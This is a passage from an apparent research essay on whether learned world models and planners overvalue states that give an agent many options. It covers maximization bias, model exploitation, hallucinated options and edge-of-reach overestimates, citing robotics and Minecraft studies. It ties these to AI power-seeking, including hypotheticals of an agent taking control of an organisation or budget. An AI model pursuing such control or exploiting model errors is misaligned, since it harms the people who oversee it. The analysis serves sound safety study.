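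How rarely an option is recorded can matter much more than the number of options. If the best door appears in one of 1,000 recordings and the planner picks a door that appears in nearly all the others, the limit rises to about 32ε. The model could be badly wrong about the best door and still have a low average error.

### A robot's grasp

Relating model errors to options requires knowing which states offer more options. Garg and colleagues estimated this from recorded data for several simulated robots. Their method learns 50 skills while learning to predict the states each skill leads to, and it adjusts the skills to make these states as different as possible.

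In a task with a walking robot and a ball, estimated empowerment rose as the robot approached the ball, peaked when the robot was right beside it, dropped sharply at the kick, and stayed low while the ball rolled out of reach. In a task with a robot arm and a block, estimated empowerment rose as the gripper approached and grasped the block, then fell while the arm carried the block through the air, because the gripper had to stay closed. Empowerment rose again when the arm put the block down and released it, since the arm could then either move away or pick the block up again.

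These maps are plausible, but Garg and colleagues could check them only qualitatively, because true empowerment is too hard to compute in continuous environments. When they adapted four earlier methods to the same recordings, they got very different results. One gave nearly every position the highest possible score, and another produced virtually unlimited values. The new maps have some indirect support, because rewarding agents for reaching high-empowerment states improved their learning in five combinations of task and dataset and did no harm in the others. However, the maps can't show options that never occur in the recordings.

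Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, also found errors in a learned model at the grasp. They used Cube, a task from the same benchmark in which an arm must use camera images to move a block to a target position. They trained a planner inside each of two existing world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, and then examined the planner's failures. LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the block would attach to the arm after a grasp that had missed it. A planner using such a model can rate a failed grasp as highly as a successful one.

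To correct the errors, Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the simulator and recorded 3,600 episodes, including its failures. They trained the world model further on an equal mix of these episodes and the original expert demonstrations, then retrained the planner. They did this twice for each model and kept the round that performed better on validation tasks, which was the first for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM.

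| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

An arm that does nothing already succeeds 56% of the time, so the adjusted score gives the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner achieves. PLDM improved by far the most, but the false grasps the researchers described were in LeWorldModel, and they became much less common after the extra training. Some of the improvement in either model may also come from retraining the planner.

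Together, these two studies suggest that a model can go wrong when the agent has many options. A plausible explanation is that the training data contains few failures. Experts seldom miss, so their demonstrations probably include many gripper movements that end with the block in the air and few that end with it still on the table. Hafner and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in Dreamer 4. At one stage of training, half of the clips came from moments when players completed a task, and the researchers left these clips out when training the model's predictions, "to avoid optimistic generations".

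But the comparison proves little about options in general. The two groups used different models, and neither measured empowerment and prediction error in the same states. Sommer and Schilling inspected failed episodes instead of comparing error rates across all phases of the task, so we can't tell whether the model was any better at predicting the carrying phase, where empowerment is lower. Contact is also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to options. A few millimetres can determine whether a grasp succeeds, even for a robot that could do nothing useful with the block afterwards.

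Other parts of the maps are evidence against the idea that models are less accurate where the agent has more options. At the maze junctions where empowerment peaked, walking follows the same physics as in any corridor. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, empowerment was very low at the teleporter entrances, where the next state is hardest to predict.

This last result follows from the definition of empowerment. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to one of eight rooms at random. The agent's choice doesn't affect where it lands, so empowerment is zero, yet even a perfect model can predict the room correctly only one time in eight. A perfect model is never wrong in the hall with eight reliable doors. Raw prediction error can therefore be highest where the agent has no options.

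### Tools and inventories in Minecraft

In Minecraft, as in Crafter, much of a player's power comes from tools and materials that take time to acquire. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, inside Dreamer 4's world model. The person used a mouse and keyboard, and the model generated the video in response. It was accurate enough for the person to complete 14 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model tested.

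The model's remaining faults included inventory items that were sometimes unclear or changed over time. Such an error can alter the agent's predicted options even if the landscape around it looks right. Limited memory may contribute, since the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video and most of a player's inventory is off screen during normal play. If so, models of this type could be particularly weak at predicting accumulated advantages, which often consist of things the agent owns but can't currently see.

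Hafner and colleagues reported how often agents obtained each item in 1,000 hour-long games, but not prediction errors for individual tools. Dreamer 4, which trained inside the world model, made a stone pickaxe in 90.1% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29.0%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Each item requires most of the earlier ones, and diamonds are hard to find even for an agent that predicts everything correctly, so this decline does not show that model error grew.

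A comparison with an earlier stage of the same agent is more informative. Before it practised inside the world model, the agent only imitated human players. It made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of games and an iron pickaxe in 16.9%, and never found a diamond. Practice in the model barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by more than two thirds. The model must have been accurate enough about the later stages of the game for practice in it to help. This is evidence against the idea that learned models always fail in option-rich states, at least when experienced players have supplied the data.

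### Low prediction error and failed plans

Even if someone had compared prediction errors between option-rich and option-poor states, we might learn little about planning from the result, because lower prediction error doesn't always make planning more successful. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained world models to predict how close an outcome is to the goal, without having to predict the outcome itself. They then trained otherwise identical models in the more usual way, to predict the next state in the network's internal representation. The usual training reduced the prediction error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but the success rate did not improve on any of the four datasets. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on a robot task called scene-play, and from 79.2% to zero on a task in which an arm moves a block seen through a camera.

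The drop to zero came from a network that had learned to represent images so that the next representation was trivially easy to predict, not from an accurate model failing. In the extreme case, a network gives every image the same representation, predicts it perfectly and retains no information about the block. The model in this comparison didn't use the well-known techniques for preventing this collapse. A fully collapsed model would have no prediction error in any state, but it would also show no options in any state.

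*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example. The researchers used LeWorldModel on the Cube task, the combination in which the false grasps occurred. For each starting state, they saved 128 candidate plans from the planner's search and executed all of them in the simulator. Different versions of the model then chose from the same list, so the researchers knew the true result of every possible choice.

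Further training reduced the model's prediction error by 23% and changed 80% of the choices, but only 13% got better and 16% got worse, while the rest made no real difference. On average, the block ended up no closer to its target. With a different model on a task called PushT, the same reduction in error closed half of the gap between the original model's choices and the choices one would make knowing the true outcomes.

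The difference depends on which errors the training removes. The planner scores each plan based on how far its predicted outcome is from the goal, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the choice. Lu and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the predicted scores to fit the true ones as well as possible, and measure the error that is left. If the predicted and true scores for one starting state have a positive correlation ρ, this error is √(1 − ρ²) as a fraction of the spread of the true scores. A correlation of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.44, and a correlation of 0.6 leaves 0.8.

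Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, reductions in the remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the chosen plans, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error. Prediction error is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to plan quality.

The quality of predicted video may be an even worse guide. In the simulated block-pushing task, Kim and colleagues examined an image-similarity measure that was also used to evaluate Dreamer 4. The 22% of decisions with the highest similarity scores had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Dreamer 4's good scores in the Nether and the End show that its model can predict how the picture changes there, but not that a planner could rely on the model.

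### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a simulator with known rules that can return to any earlier state. Crafter would be suitable, as would a gridworld with keys, tools and doors. Several agents, including a random one, a reward-trained one and an expert, would each collect a dataset. Researchers would train a number of world models on each dataset, so that one unusual model couldn't decide the result, and measure four things in a large sample of states:

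- Empowerment over a fixed number of steps, calculated from the simulator's true rules. Calculating it from the learned model would be circular, since a model that has missed an option would also leave it out of the count.
- The number of times the training data include each action in that state, or in states that are practically the same.
- Prediction error for every available action, including those that the collecting agent never tried. As Lu and colleagues did with their saved plans, the researchers would execute each action from the same restored state. They should express the error in physical quantities such as positions and inventory items, because errors in internal representations aren't comparable between models. They should also subtract the error that a perfect model would make.
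- Signed value error, meaning the predicted value of the state minus its true value, for many different goals. In option-rich states, mostly negative errors would indicate masking and mostly positive ones amplification.

The simplest analysis would fit the equation

log(error) = a + b · log(n) + c · (empowerment)

where n is the number of times the data include the action. (Actions with no data would need separate treatment, because log 0 is undefined.) If the square-root rule explained everything, b would be −1/2 and c would be zero. A positive c would mean that predictions are worse in option-rich states even with the same amount of data. A negative c would mean that they are better, perhaps because the network can generalise from one option to another. The equation should also include other causes of difficulty, such as physical contact and changes to the inventory.

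The result will depend on what the researchers hold fixed. Comparing states with equally many visits is the better way to find out whether models are worse in option-rich states in practice. In that comparison, the model may look 2.8 times worse in the hall than in the corridor only because the hall's eight doors share the visits. The difference disappears when researchers compare actions with equally many trials, which is the better way to find out whether the options themselves make models worse.

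Another drawback of data from ordinary play is that rare states differ from common ones in many ways. The researchers could avoid this by assigning coverage at random, restoring each state and trying its actions 0, 1, 10 or 100 times regardless of its empowerment. They could also vary the number of options directly by building the same hall with one, two, four or eight working doors and locking the others. Kim and colleagues varied coverage but not the number of options, while this experiment would vary both independently.

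Finally, the researchers should report signed errors separately for randomly chosen actions and for actions the planner prefers, because maximization bias tends to push the errors for preferred actions upward.

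## Why can a state with many options look too good even if the model is equally accurate everywhere?

A planner can overvalue the hall even if the model predicts the hall's rooms as accurately as the corridor's. Suppose all nine rooms in the fork example are worth 0.5 to the agent, and each of the model's estimates is randomly off, and as likely to be too high as too low. The corridor has one estimate, which is right on average. In the hall, the planner picks the highest of eight estimates. The highest is usually an overestimate, so the hall's predicted value is too high on average.

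The same is true of any random estimates X₁, …, X_m:

E[max X_i] ≥ max E[X_i]

If the estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the truly best option equals its true value on average. The highest estimate is never lower than that estimate, so its average is at least the best option's true value. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the average highest estimate equals that true value only if the best option always gets the highest estimate.

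This is the maximization bias, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In the paper's simplest example, someone chooses among three alternatives that are all worth zero, using independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person should expect to be disappointed by that much.

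### How the bias grows with the number of options

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from experience. Each update uses the highest estimated value in the next state. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, state the result, independent errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε make the update too high by up to

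γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of actions in the next state. The bias reaches this limit when all m actions are equally good.

The formula comes from the same calculation as the hall's POWER. The highest of m uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching the interval to [−ε, ε] gives 2ε × m/(m + 1) − ε, which simplifies to ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). The factor γ appears because the next state is one step away. Q-learning has no world model, but a planner that picks the highest predicted return also takes a maximum over estimates that contain errors.

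In the fork, with ε = 0.2 and γ close to 1, the bias is zero for the corridor and 0.2 × 7/9, or about 0.16, for the hall. Amplification can therefore occur even when the model is no less accurate in option-rich states.

The bias can change the agent's choice. Suppose the corridor's room is worth 0.6 and the hall's rooms are still worth 0.5 each, so the agent should turn left. If the model's estimates can be up to 0.2 too high or too low, the agent wrongly turns right 64% of the time. If the hall had only one door, it would wrongly turn right 28% of the time. These wrong turns are model exploitation, even though the model is no less accurate in the hall than in the corridor.

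However, an agent with a randomly drawn goal doesn't turn right more often than it should. If the nine rooms have independent rewards and independent errors, each room is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the agent turns right with probability 8/9, which is also the probability that the best room is on the right. The agent wrongly turns right as often as it wrongly turns left. But the corridor is best for only one goal in nine, so agents with those goals turn the wrong way eight times as often as agents with other goals. The hall's predicted value is still too high, averaging 0.93 instead of 0.89. If entering the hall required giving up some reward, the agent would on average be willing to give up too much.

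With uniform errors, the bias can't exceed ε, and eight options produce 78% of that. With normally distributed errors, the bias has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. If their standard deviation is 1, the bias is 0.56 for two equally good options, 1.42 for eight, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. This growth matters for planners that compare many sequences of actions. Eight choices at each of three steps give 512 sequences, and if their errors are independent, the highest error averages about 3.

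### A bad state that looks good

In a textbook example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, an agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to a second state with many actions. Each of those actions ends the episode with a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore a mistake, but early in training a Q-learning agent goes left most of the time. The agent chooses at random 10% of the time, so even a perfect learner would go left in 5% of episodes. With the textbook's settings, Q-learning goes left in about 10% of episodes even in the long run.

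Suppose the second state has eight actions and the agent has tried each one once. The highest of the eight results averages 1.42 − 0.1, or about 1.3, although every action loses 0.1 on average. The table shows the results for larger samples, alongside those for a second state with only one action.

| Samples per action | Average highest estimate, eight actions | Chance that going left looks better, eight actions | Chance that going left looks better, one action |
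|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 98% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 89% | 24% |
| 200 | 0.00 | 48% | 8% |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Each action's estimate is equally accurate in the last two columns, so the difference between them comes entirely from the number of actions. The bias is 1.42/√n for n samples per action, so bringing it below 0.1 takes about 200 samples of each action. Even then, the agent is almost as likely to prefer the wrong direction as the right one.

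A Q-learning agent gradually corrects this mistake with new data, but a planner with a fixed model repeats it every time it faces the choice.

The bias is larger when the options share a fixed amount of data. Van Hasselt simulated 100,000 visitors to a website, divided equally among advertisements that all had a true click rate of 50%. With 1,000 advertisements, the highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high. With ten, the expected bias is about 0.8 points. Most of the difference comes from the smaller samples. With 1,000 advertisements, each gets a hundredth as many visitors as it would with ten, which makes the typical error ten times as large. Taking the highest of 1,000 estimates instead of ten only about doubles the bias.

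### How the bias reaches earlier states

A planner calculates the value of going left from the value of the next state. If it overestimates the next state's value, it also overestimates the value of going left, by γ times as much. In a longer problem, the error passes back to every earlier state from which the agent plans to go that way.

The overestimate can also grow as it passes back from later states to earlier ones. Lee, Hu and He (2021) point out in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* that the error may increase each time it passes through another maximum. If a plan leads through ten halls in a row, each with eight equally good exits and fresh errors of up to 0.2, the first hall's value can be too high by about 1.6, compared with 0.16 for a single hall. Thrun and Schwartz observed something similar in a simulated robot with five actions and a reward of 1 for reaching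 a goal. With one of the less successful types of network they tried, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

Thrun and Schwartz also calculated how large ε can be before Q-learning should fail in a bad case, where the only reward is 1 at the end of a path. For a path of 60 steps, the limit is 0.019 with two actions per state, 0.009 with five, and 0.007 with twenty. For a path of ten steps with five actions per state, it is 0.065. The length of the path matters more than the number of options, at least when errors are uniform.

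Van Hasselt and colleagues note that an overestimate does no harm if it is the same everywhere. If both branches of the fork led to halls with eight equally good rooms, both would look too good by 0.16 on average, and neither would have a systematic advantage. So the bias is most likely to distort choices when states differ in how many actions they offer. Lee and colleagues single out this case as a problem for learning, because an agent that explores by following its current estimates will favour the actions with the largest bias.

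The best evidence that overestimates do harm in practice comes from Van Hasselt and colleagues, who studied DQN, an agent that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on Atari games. DQN's value estimates ended up well above the returns its policy earned. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores dropped when the overestimates began. A modified agent with a smaller bias had more accurate estimates and scored much higher on several games. But a DQN agent chooses from the same list of actions throughout a game, so we can't use these results to judge how much harm comes from differences in the number of options.

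Some agents are designed to overrate actions they have little data on, so that they explore. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from maximization bias, which they describe as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". With maximization bias, the agent uses a state's inflated value like any other learned estimate, and its uncertainty about that state may be no higher than for other states.

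### When the bias is small

The calculations so far mostly assume that the options are equally good, which is the worst case. The bias shrinks when one option is clearly best, because an error then seldom pushes another option above it. Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 with a spacing of 1, 0.21 with a spacing of 2 and 0.07 with a spacing of 3. These figures come from their 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had put the disappointment at a spacing of 1 at only 0.22. Disappointment also includes the loss from sometimes choosing a worse alternative, so the bias in the predicted value of the whole state is somewhat smaller.

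Thrun and Schwartz expect a large bias in navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, and a small one in board games, where few moves are good. The bias therefore depends on how many options are nearly best for the agent's own goal, while POWER and empowerment also count options that are useful only for other goals. If one room off the hall is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0, errors of up to 0.2 can't change which room looks best, and the hall's predicted value is unbiased.

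But options can also be equally good because they are all worthless. Under the picky goals described earlier, each room has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives none. For 92% of these goals, none of the hall's eight rooms gives a reward, and the hall looks too good by 0.16 on average. Over all picky goals, the hall's predicted value averages about 0.22, nearly three times its true POWER of 0.077. The corridor's predicted value is correct on average, at 0.01. These figures assume that the model's errors are as large for worthless rooms as for valuable ones, which may be too pessimistic.

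The bias is also smaller when the options share errors. If the model overrates all eight rooms by the same amount, the hall looks too good, but a shared error is equally likely to make it look too bad. Only differences between the errors bias the hall's estimated value upward on average. For equally good options with normally distributed errors, a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ). With eight options and a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls from 1.42 to 0.71 standard deviations. Waltz and Okhrin found the same tendency in simulations with two options in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022).

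This probably matters for world models, which use one network to predict the results of all actions. Min and colleagues found that the error shared by all actions usually makes up most of the prediction error. If the same is true of errors in predicted returns, treating the whole error as independent will greatly overstate the bias.

Waltz and Okhrin also tested what happens when successive samples of the same option resemble each other, as neighbouring moments in a recording often do. This increased the bias, because each new sample adds less information. For example, if the correlation between one sample and the next is 0.5, 300 samples give only about as much information as 100 independent ones. Correlations between successive samples affected the bias much more than correlations between options did.

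In simulations by van Hasselt and colleagues with normal errors, the bias rose with the number of actions, even though their lower limit on the bias falls. They call the falling limit an artifact. It applies to a state with m equally good actions, where the errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The bias is this small only if the model badly underrates one action and slightly overrates all the others by the same amount. If it instead badly overrates one action and slightly underrates the rest, the bias reaches its maximum of √(C(m − 1)). For eight actions and C = 1, the two limits are 0.38 and 2.65, and independent normal errors give a bias of about 1.4.

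### Corrections that overshoot

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian statistics. This pulls each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates further. It removes the expected disappointment if the prior expectations are right, but an unsuitable prior can leave most of the bias in place. Van Hasselt gives an example that amounts to flipping two fair coins twice each and estimating the chance of heads for the better coin. The true answer is 0.5. A Bayesian estimate that initially considers every chance of heads equally likely averages 0.658. Simply taking the higher observed share of heads averages 0.688, so the correction removes only about a sixth of the bias. (Van Hasselt gives 0.656 for the simple method and concludes that the Bayesian estimate is worse, but this appears to be an arithmetic error.)

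A double estimator corrects the bias without a prior. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced the method, which uses one half of the data to choose an action and the other, independent half to estimate that action's value. A lucky error that makes an action look good in the first half does not raise its estimate in the second. If all the hall's rooms are equally good, the estimate is right on average.

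If the rooms differ in value, the estimate is too low on average, because the first half of the data sometimes selects a worse room and the second half then correctly gives that room's lower value. Suppose a state has two options worth 1 and 0, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two estimates averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. Choosing with one set of estimates and evaluating with a separate, equally accurate set gives an average of 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. Splitting one dataset to get the two sets makes each noisier, which lowers the average to 0.69.

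Van Hasselt found a similar reversal in another simulation of advertisements, with true click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%. The ordinary maximum was more accurate than any of the split-data methods he tried when there were 30 advertisements, but the least accurate when there were 3,000. He also notes that no estimator is unbiased for every set of options, so some error in one direction or the other is unavoidable without further knowledge of the problem. *ADDQ* (2025) points out that the underestimation can also occur in Sutton and Barto's example.

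The underestimation may also depend on the number of options. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on a problem with one state and between 20 and 80 actions. Every action's reward had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest value was too high and Double Q-learning's was too low, and both errors were larger with more actions.

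The second finding is surprising, because a double estimator should have no bias when all options are equally good. How the agent collects data may explain it. If an action has a few unlucky results, the agent mostly stops trying it, so its estimate stays low. An action with lucky results gets more trials, which bring its estimate back down. Most estimates could then end up too low. A world model trained on a fixed dataset wouldn't have this problem unless the agent that collected the data had behaved the same way.

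Li and colleagues propose a compromise in which one set of estimates selects the K best-looking actions and the other picks the best of those. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions it has the upward bias of ordinary Q-learning. Some K in between should roughly cancel the two biases, but the right K depends on the problem. A K that works well for states with few options, such as the corridor, could still overestimate or underestimate the hall's value.

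## When do model errors make power look more attractive than it is?

Maximization bias arises even if a model's errors are equally large everywhere, but other overestimates depend on where the model is wrong. A model can predict a way through a solid wall, or leave out small risks that add up over a long plan. An agent can also overrate a state because it doesn't simulate what would happen next, or because its designers made it optimistic about anything unfamiliar. Each of these errors can make power look more valuable than it is. But no experiment has shown that any of them inflates the value of option-rich states more than that of other states, and some probably inflate the value of option-poor states more.

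### Doors that are not there

*MEND* (2026), which presents a method for finding and correcting errors in world models, calls a prediction hallucinated if the environment's true dynamics don't allow it. An invented option is a hallucinated prediction that seems to give the agent a choice. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which a real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the model predicts that the agent can cut through a wall and arrive in three.

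Such errors are more likely in unfamiliar places. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how a model can reconstruct a new maze with the agent and the goal in the right positions but with the walls of a different maze from its training data. These errors can hide real options as well as add false ones, and which effect is larger depends on how many options a state really has. Suppose the model gets each of a cell's four sides wrong 10% of the time, replacing a wall with a gap or a gap with a wall. A dead end with one exit then appears to have 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 exits on average, while a crossing with four exits appears to have 3.6.

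The same applies to tools in Crafter. The model could wrongly predict that any of a beginner's ten useless actions will work, while a well-equipped player may have no useless actions left to misjudge. On average, such errors should make weak positions look stronger and strong positions look weaker. More data should reduce these errors, since a model trained on thousands of failed attempts to make an iron pickaxe should learn that beginners can't make one. A model is therefore most likely to predict options that don't exist in states that offer few real options and seldom appear in the data.

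However, a planner picks the route that looks best in the model. It will often plan to go through an imaginary gap if that seems to lead to the goal, but an imaginary wall only makes it take another route. So even if the model invents and removes options equally often, the chosen plan will tend to use the invented ones.

More searching can make this worse. One task in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* requires the agent to get through a door between two rooms. The planner's plans succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search, but in 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, later plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.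 In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that planners tend to exploit model errors where sparse data leave the model uncertain. But most of the failing plans in the two-room task seemed to end in familiar states, since all but one had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. Part of the problem was that position labels in the training data didn't match the images. A planner can therefore exploit an error in a predicted step even when the plan's final state is common and gives the agent no power.

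An experiment in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) comes closer to an example of a power that exists only in the model. They trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where the player has to avoid fireballs shot by monsters across a room. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the agent learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. The model clearly overstated the agent's control over its future, but this happened during ordinary play, when the agent had not acquired any special advantage.

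### Luck and other people's choices

A planner can overrate power even if its model is correct. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. One action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4. The second action is better, with an average reward of 5 instead of 0. But some planners search for the most rewarding sequence of actions and outcomes together, as if the agent could choose both. Such a planner picks the first action because it can lead to a reward of 10.

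This treats luck as an option. Such a planner would mistake a teleporter with eight random destinations for a hall with eight doors.

Other people's choices cause the same problem. Suppose an agent can take control of an organisation only if five people give way, and each independently gives way half the time. The plan works one time in 32, but a planner that searches for the best sequence of events will find the one in which all five give way.

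Villaflor and colleagues studied simulated driving, where the same turn can be safe or cause a crash depending on what other drivers intend. They also cite an experiment in which MuZero's performance at chess collapsed when the agent treated its opponent as an unknown part of the environment. Chess is probably the closer analogy to power-seeking, because the opponent tries to counter the player's gains.

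The best reason to expect model errors to make power in particular look too attractive is that the training data may show little resistance to people who seek it. People often resist someone who is taking control of something they want, but records of ordinary cooperation contain few examples of this. A model trained on those records could predict that others will be as helpful to an agent taking over a budget as to one asking for a small payment. This is plausible, but neither the driving experiments nor the chess result tests it.

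### Small errors in long plans

The benefits of power often come late, so its predicted value depends on a long chain of predictions. Suppose a plan needs 60 steps to gain control of something, and each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan. If the model leaves out this risk, it predicts certain success, although the real chance is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. For a one-step plan, the same omission raises the predicted chance of success by only one percentage point.

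If the model instead includes a 1% risk at each step that doesn't exist, it underrates the 60-step plan by 45 points. A longer plan makes the error larger but doesn't determine whether the model overrates or underrates the plan. Sommer and Schilling found false grasps, which suggest that models trained on expert demonstrations may tend to leave risks out.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a general theory of when such errors change the ranking of plans. Let T be the true transition function, T′ the model's version and J the expected return of a policy. The model is exploitable if it reverses the true order of some pair of policies π and π′:

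J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The paper proves that almost every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, as long as the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the true order and cases where all policies do equally well, either in the model or in reality. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

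The theorem proves that reversals exist, but not whether they make power look better or worse than it is. Suppose the hall is really better than the corridor but the model ranks the corridor higher. The model then understates the value of power. If we swap the model with reality, the same two policies give a case where the model overstates it. Both cases count as exploitation under the definition. The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will find the two policies that the model misranks, or that either one leads to an option-rich state.

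The paper also calculates how large the reversals can be. A model is ε-exploitable if both inequalities hold by more than ε. Let δ be the model's worst transition error, which is the largest gap between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than the safe horizon

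H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst error of 0.01 therefore allows a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing that error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to 101 steps, about nine times as far.

Part of the reason is that a fixed tolerance becomes stricter at longer horizons. The maximum return is 11 at the shorter horizon and 101 at the longer one, so a tolerance of 1 falls from 9% of the maximum to 1%. If we instead keep the tolerance at one eleventh of the maximum, the safe horizon becomes 1 + 0.1/δ, or 1,001 steps for an error δ of 0.0001.

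Because δ is the worst error anywhere, one bad prediction in a rare state can determine the safe horizon. The earlier model that swaps two of the hall's doors has δ = 1, so a tolerance of 1 permits only two steps, even though the swap is harmless for most goals. The rare state could as easily be a dead end as a hall. Learned models often fall far short of the condition. In 10 × 10 mazes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues' models predicted about 88% of transitions correctly before repair and 97% after.

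The formula gives the longest horizon that is safe for every model with a given worst error, so a particular model may remain reliable for much longer. Looking further ahead can also improve planning. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner received only the first observation and then relied entirely on its predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and 36% when it predicted thirty. A short predicted sequence often ends far from the goal, which makes it hard to tell whether the plan is working.

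### States whose value the agent never checks

Designers often keep imagined sequences short to limit the build-up of errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can cause severe overestimates of its own. They studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and a world model, roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts from a recorded state and uses the model to imagine k steps.
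2. For each imagined step from s to s′, the agent updates the value of its action in s. The new target is the predicted reward plus γ times its current estimate of the value of s′.
3. The agent can reach some states only on the last imagined step, whatever it does. It never imagines an action from these states, so it never updates their values.
4. The agent still uses those values as targets for earlier states. If one of them is too high, the agent learns to head for that state, and nothing corrects the estimate.

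Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. In the fork example, suppose the recorded data stop at the fork and k is 1. The agent simulates entering the corridor or the hall but never simulates opening a door. Its choice depends on whatever values its network happens to give the corridor and the hall.

The overestimates can also compound. One network estimates the values of all states, so raising the value of a state near the edge may also raise the values of states beyond it. The next targets are then computed from these higher values. If the unchecked value is always 10% higher than its neighbour's and γ is 0.99, each round multiplies the estimates by 1.089. After 100 rounds they are about 5,000 times as high.

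In one experiment, the agent's value estimates grew exponentially. Errors in the predicted rewards could explain this growth only if those rewards had reached around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards.

Sims and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which should have helped if model errors were the only problem. They tested MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions, on nine datasets from simulated running and hopping robots. Its score fell by more than 80% on five datasets and by 22% and 31% on two others, and hardly changed on the remaining two. The penalty had been keeping the unchecked values low by accident, and it disappeared with the perfect model because there was no uncertainty to penalise.

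In a simpler environment, the agent moved around a two-dimensional plane and imagined 10 steps at a time instead of the full 30-step episode. It improved at first, then started to aim for states it had never checked, and eventually ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The researchers fixed this by supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

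Strictly speaking, this is an error in the agent's values, not in its world model. But it suggests how rarity could lead to overestimation, because a state many steps from anything in the data is more likely to lie at the edge of what the agent imagines. Other states at the same distance are just as unchecked, however many exits they have, so extra exits matter only through maximization bias. If a source of power is more than k steps from the data, the agent never imagines reaching it.

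Planners that search each time they act can have a similar problem. Many look only a few steps ahead and add a learned estimate of the final state's value. TD-MPC2, an agent for robot control, plans three steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the estimate gets a weight of 0.99³, or about 0.97, so the predicted benefit of any later payoff depends almost entirely on it. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, note that such planners may evaluate actions missing from their training data, and cite evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates values.

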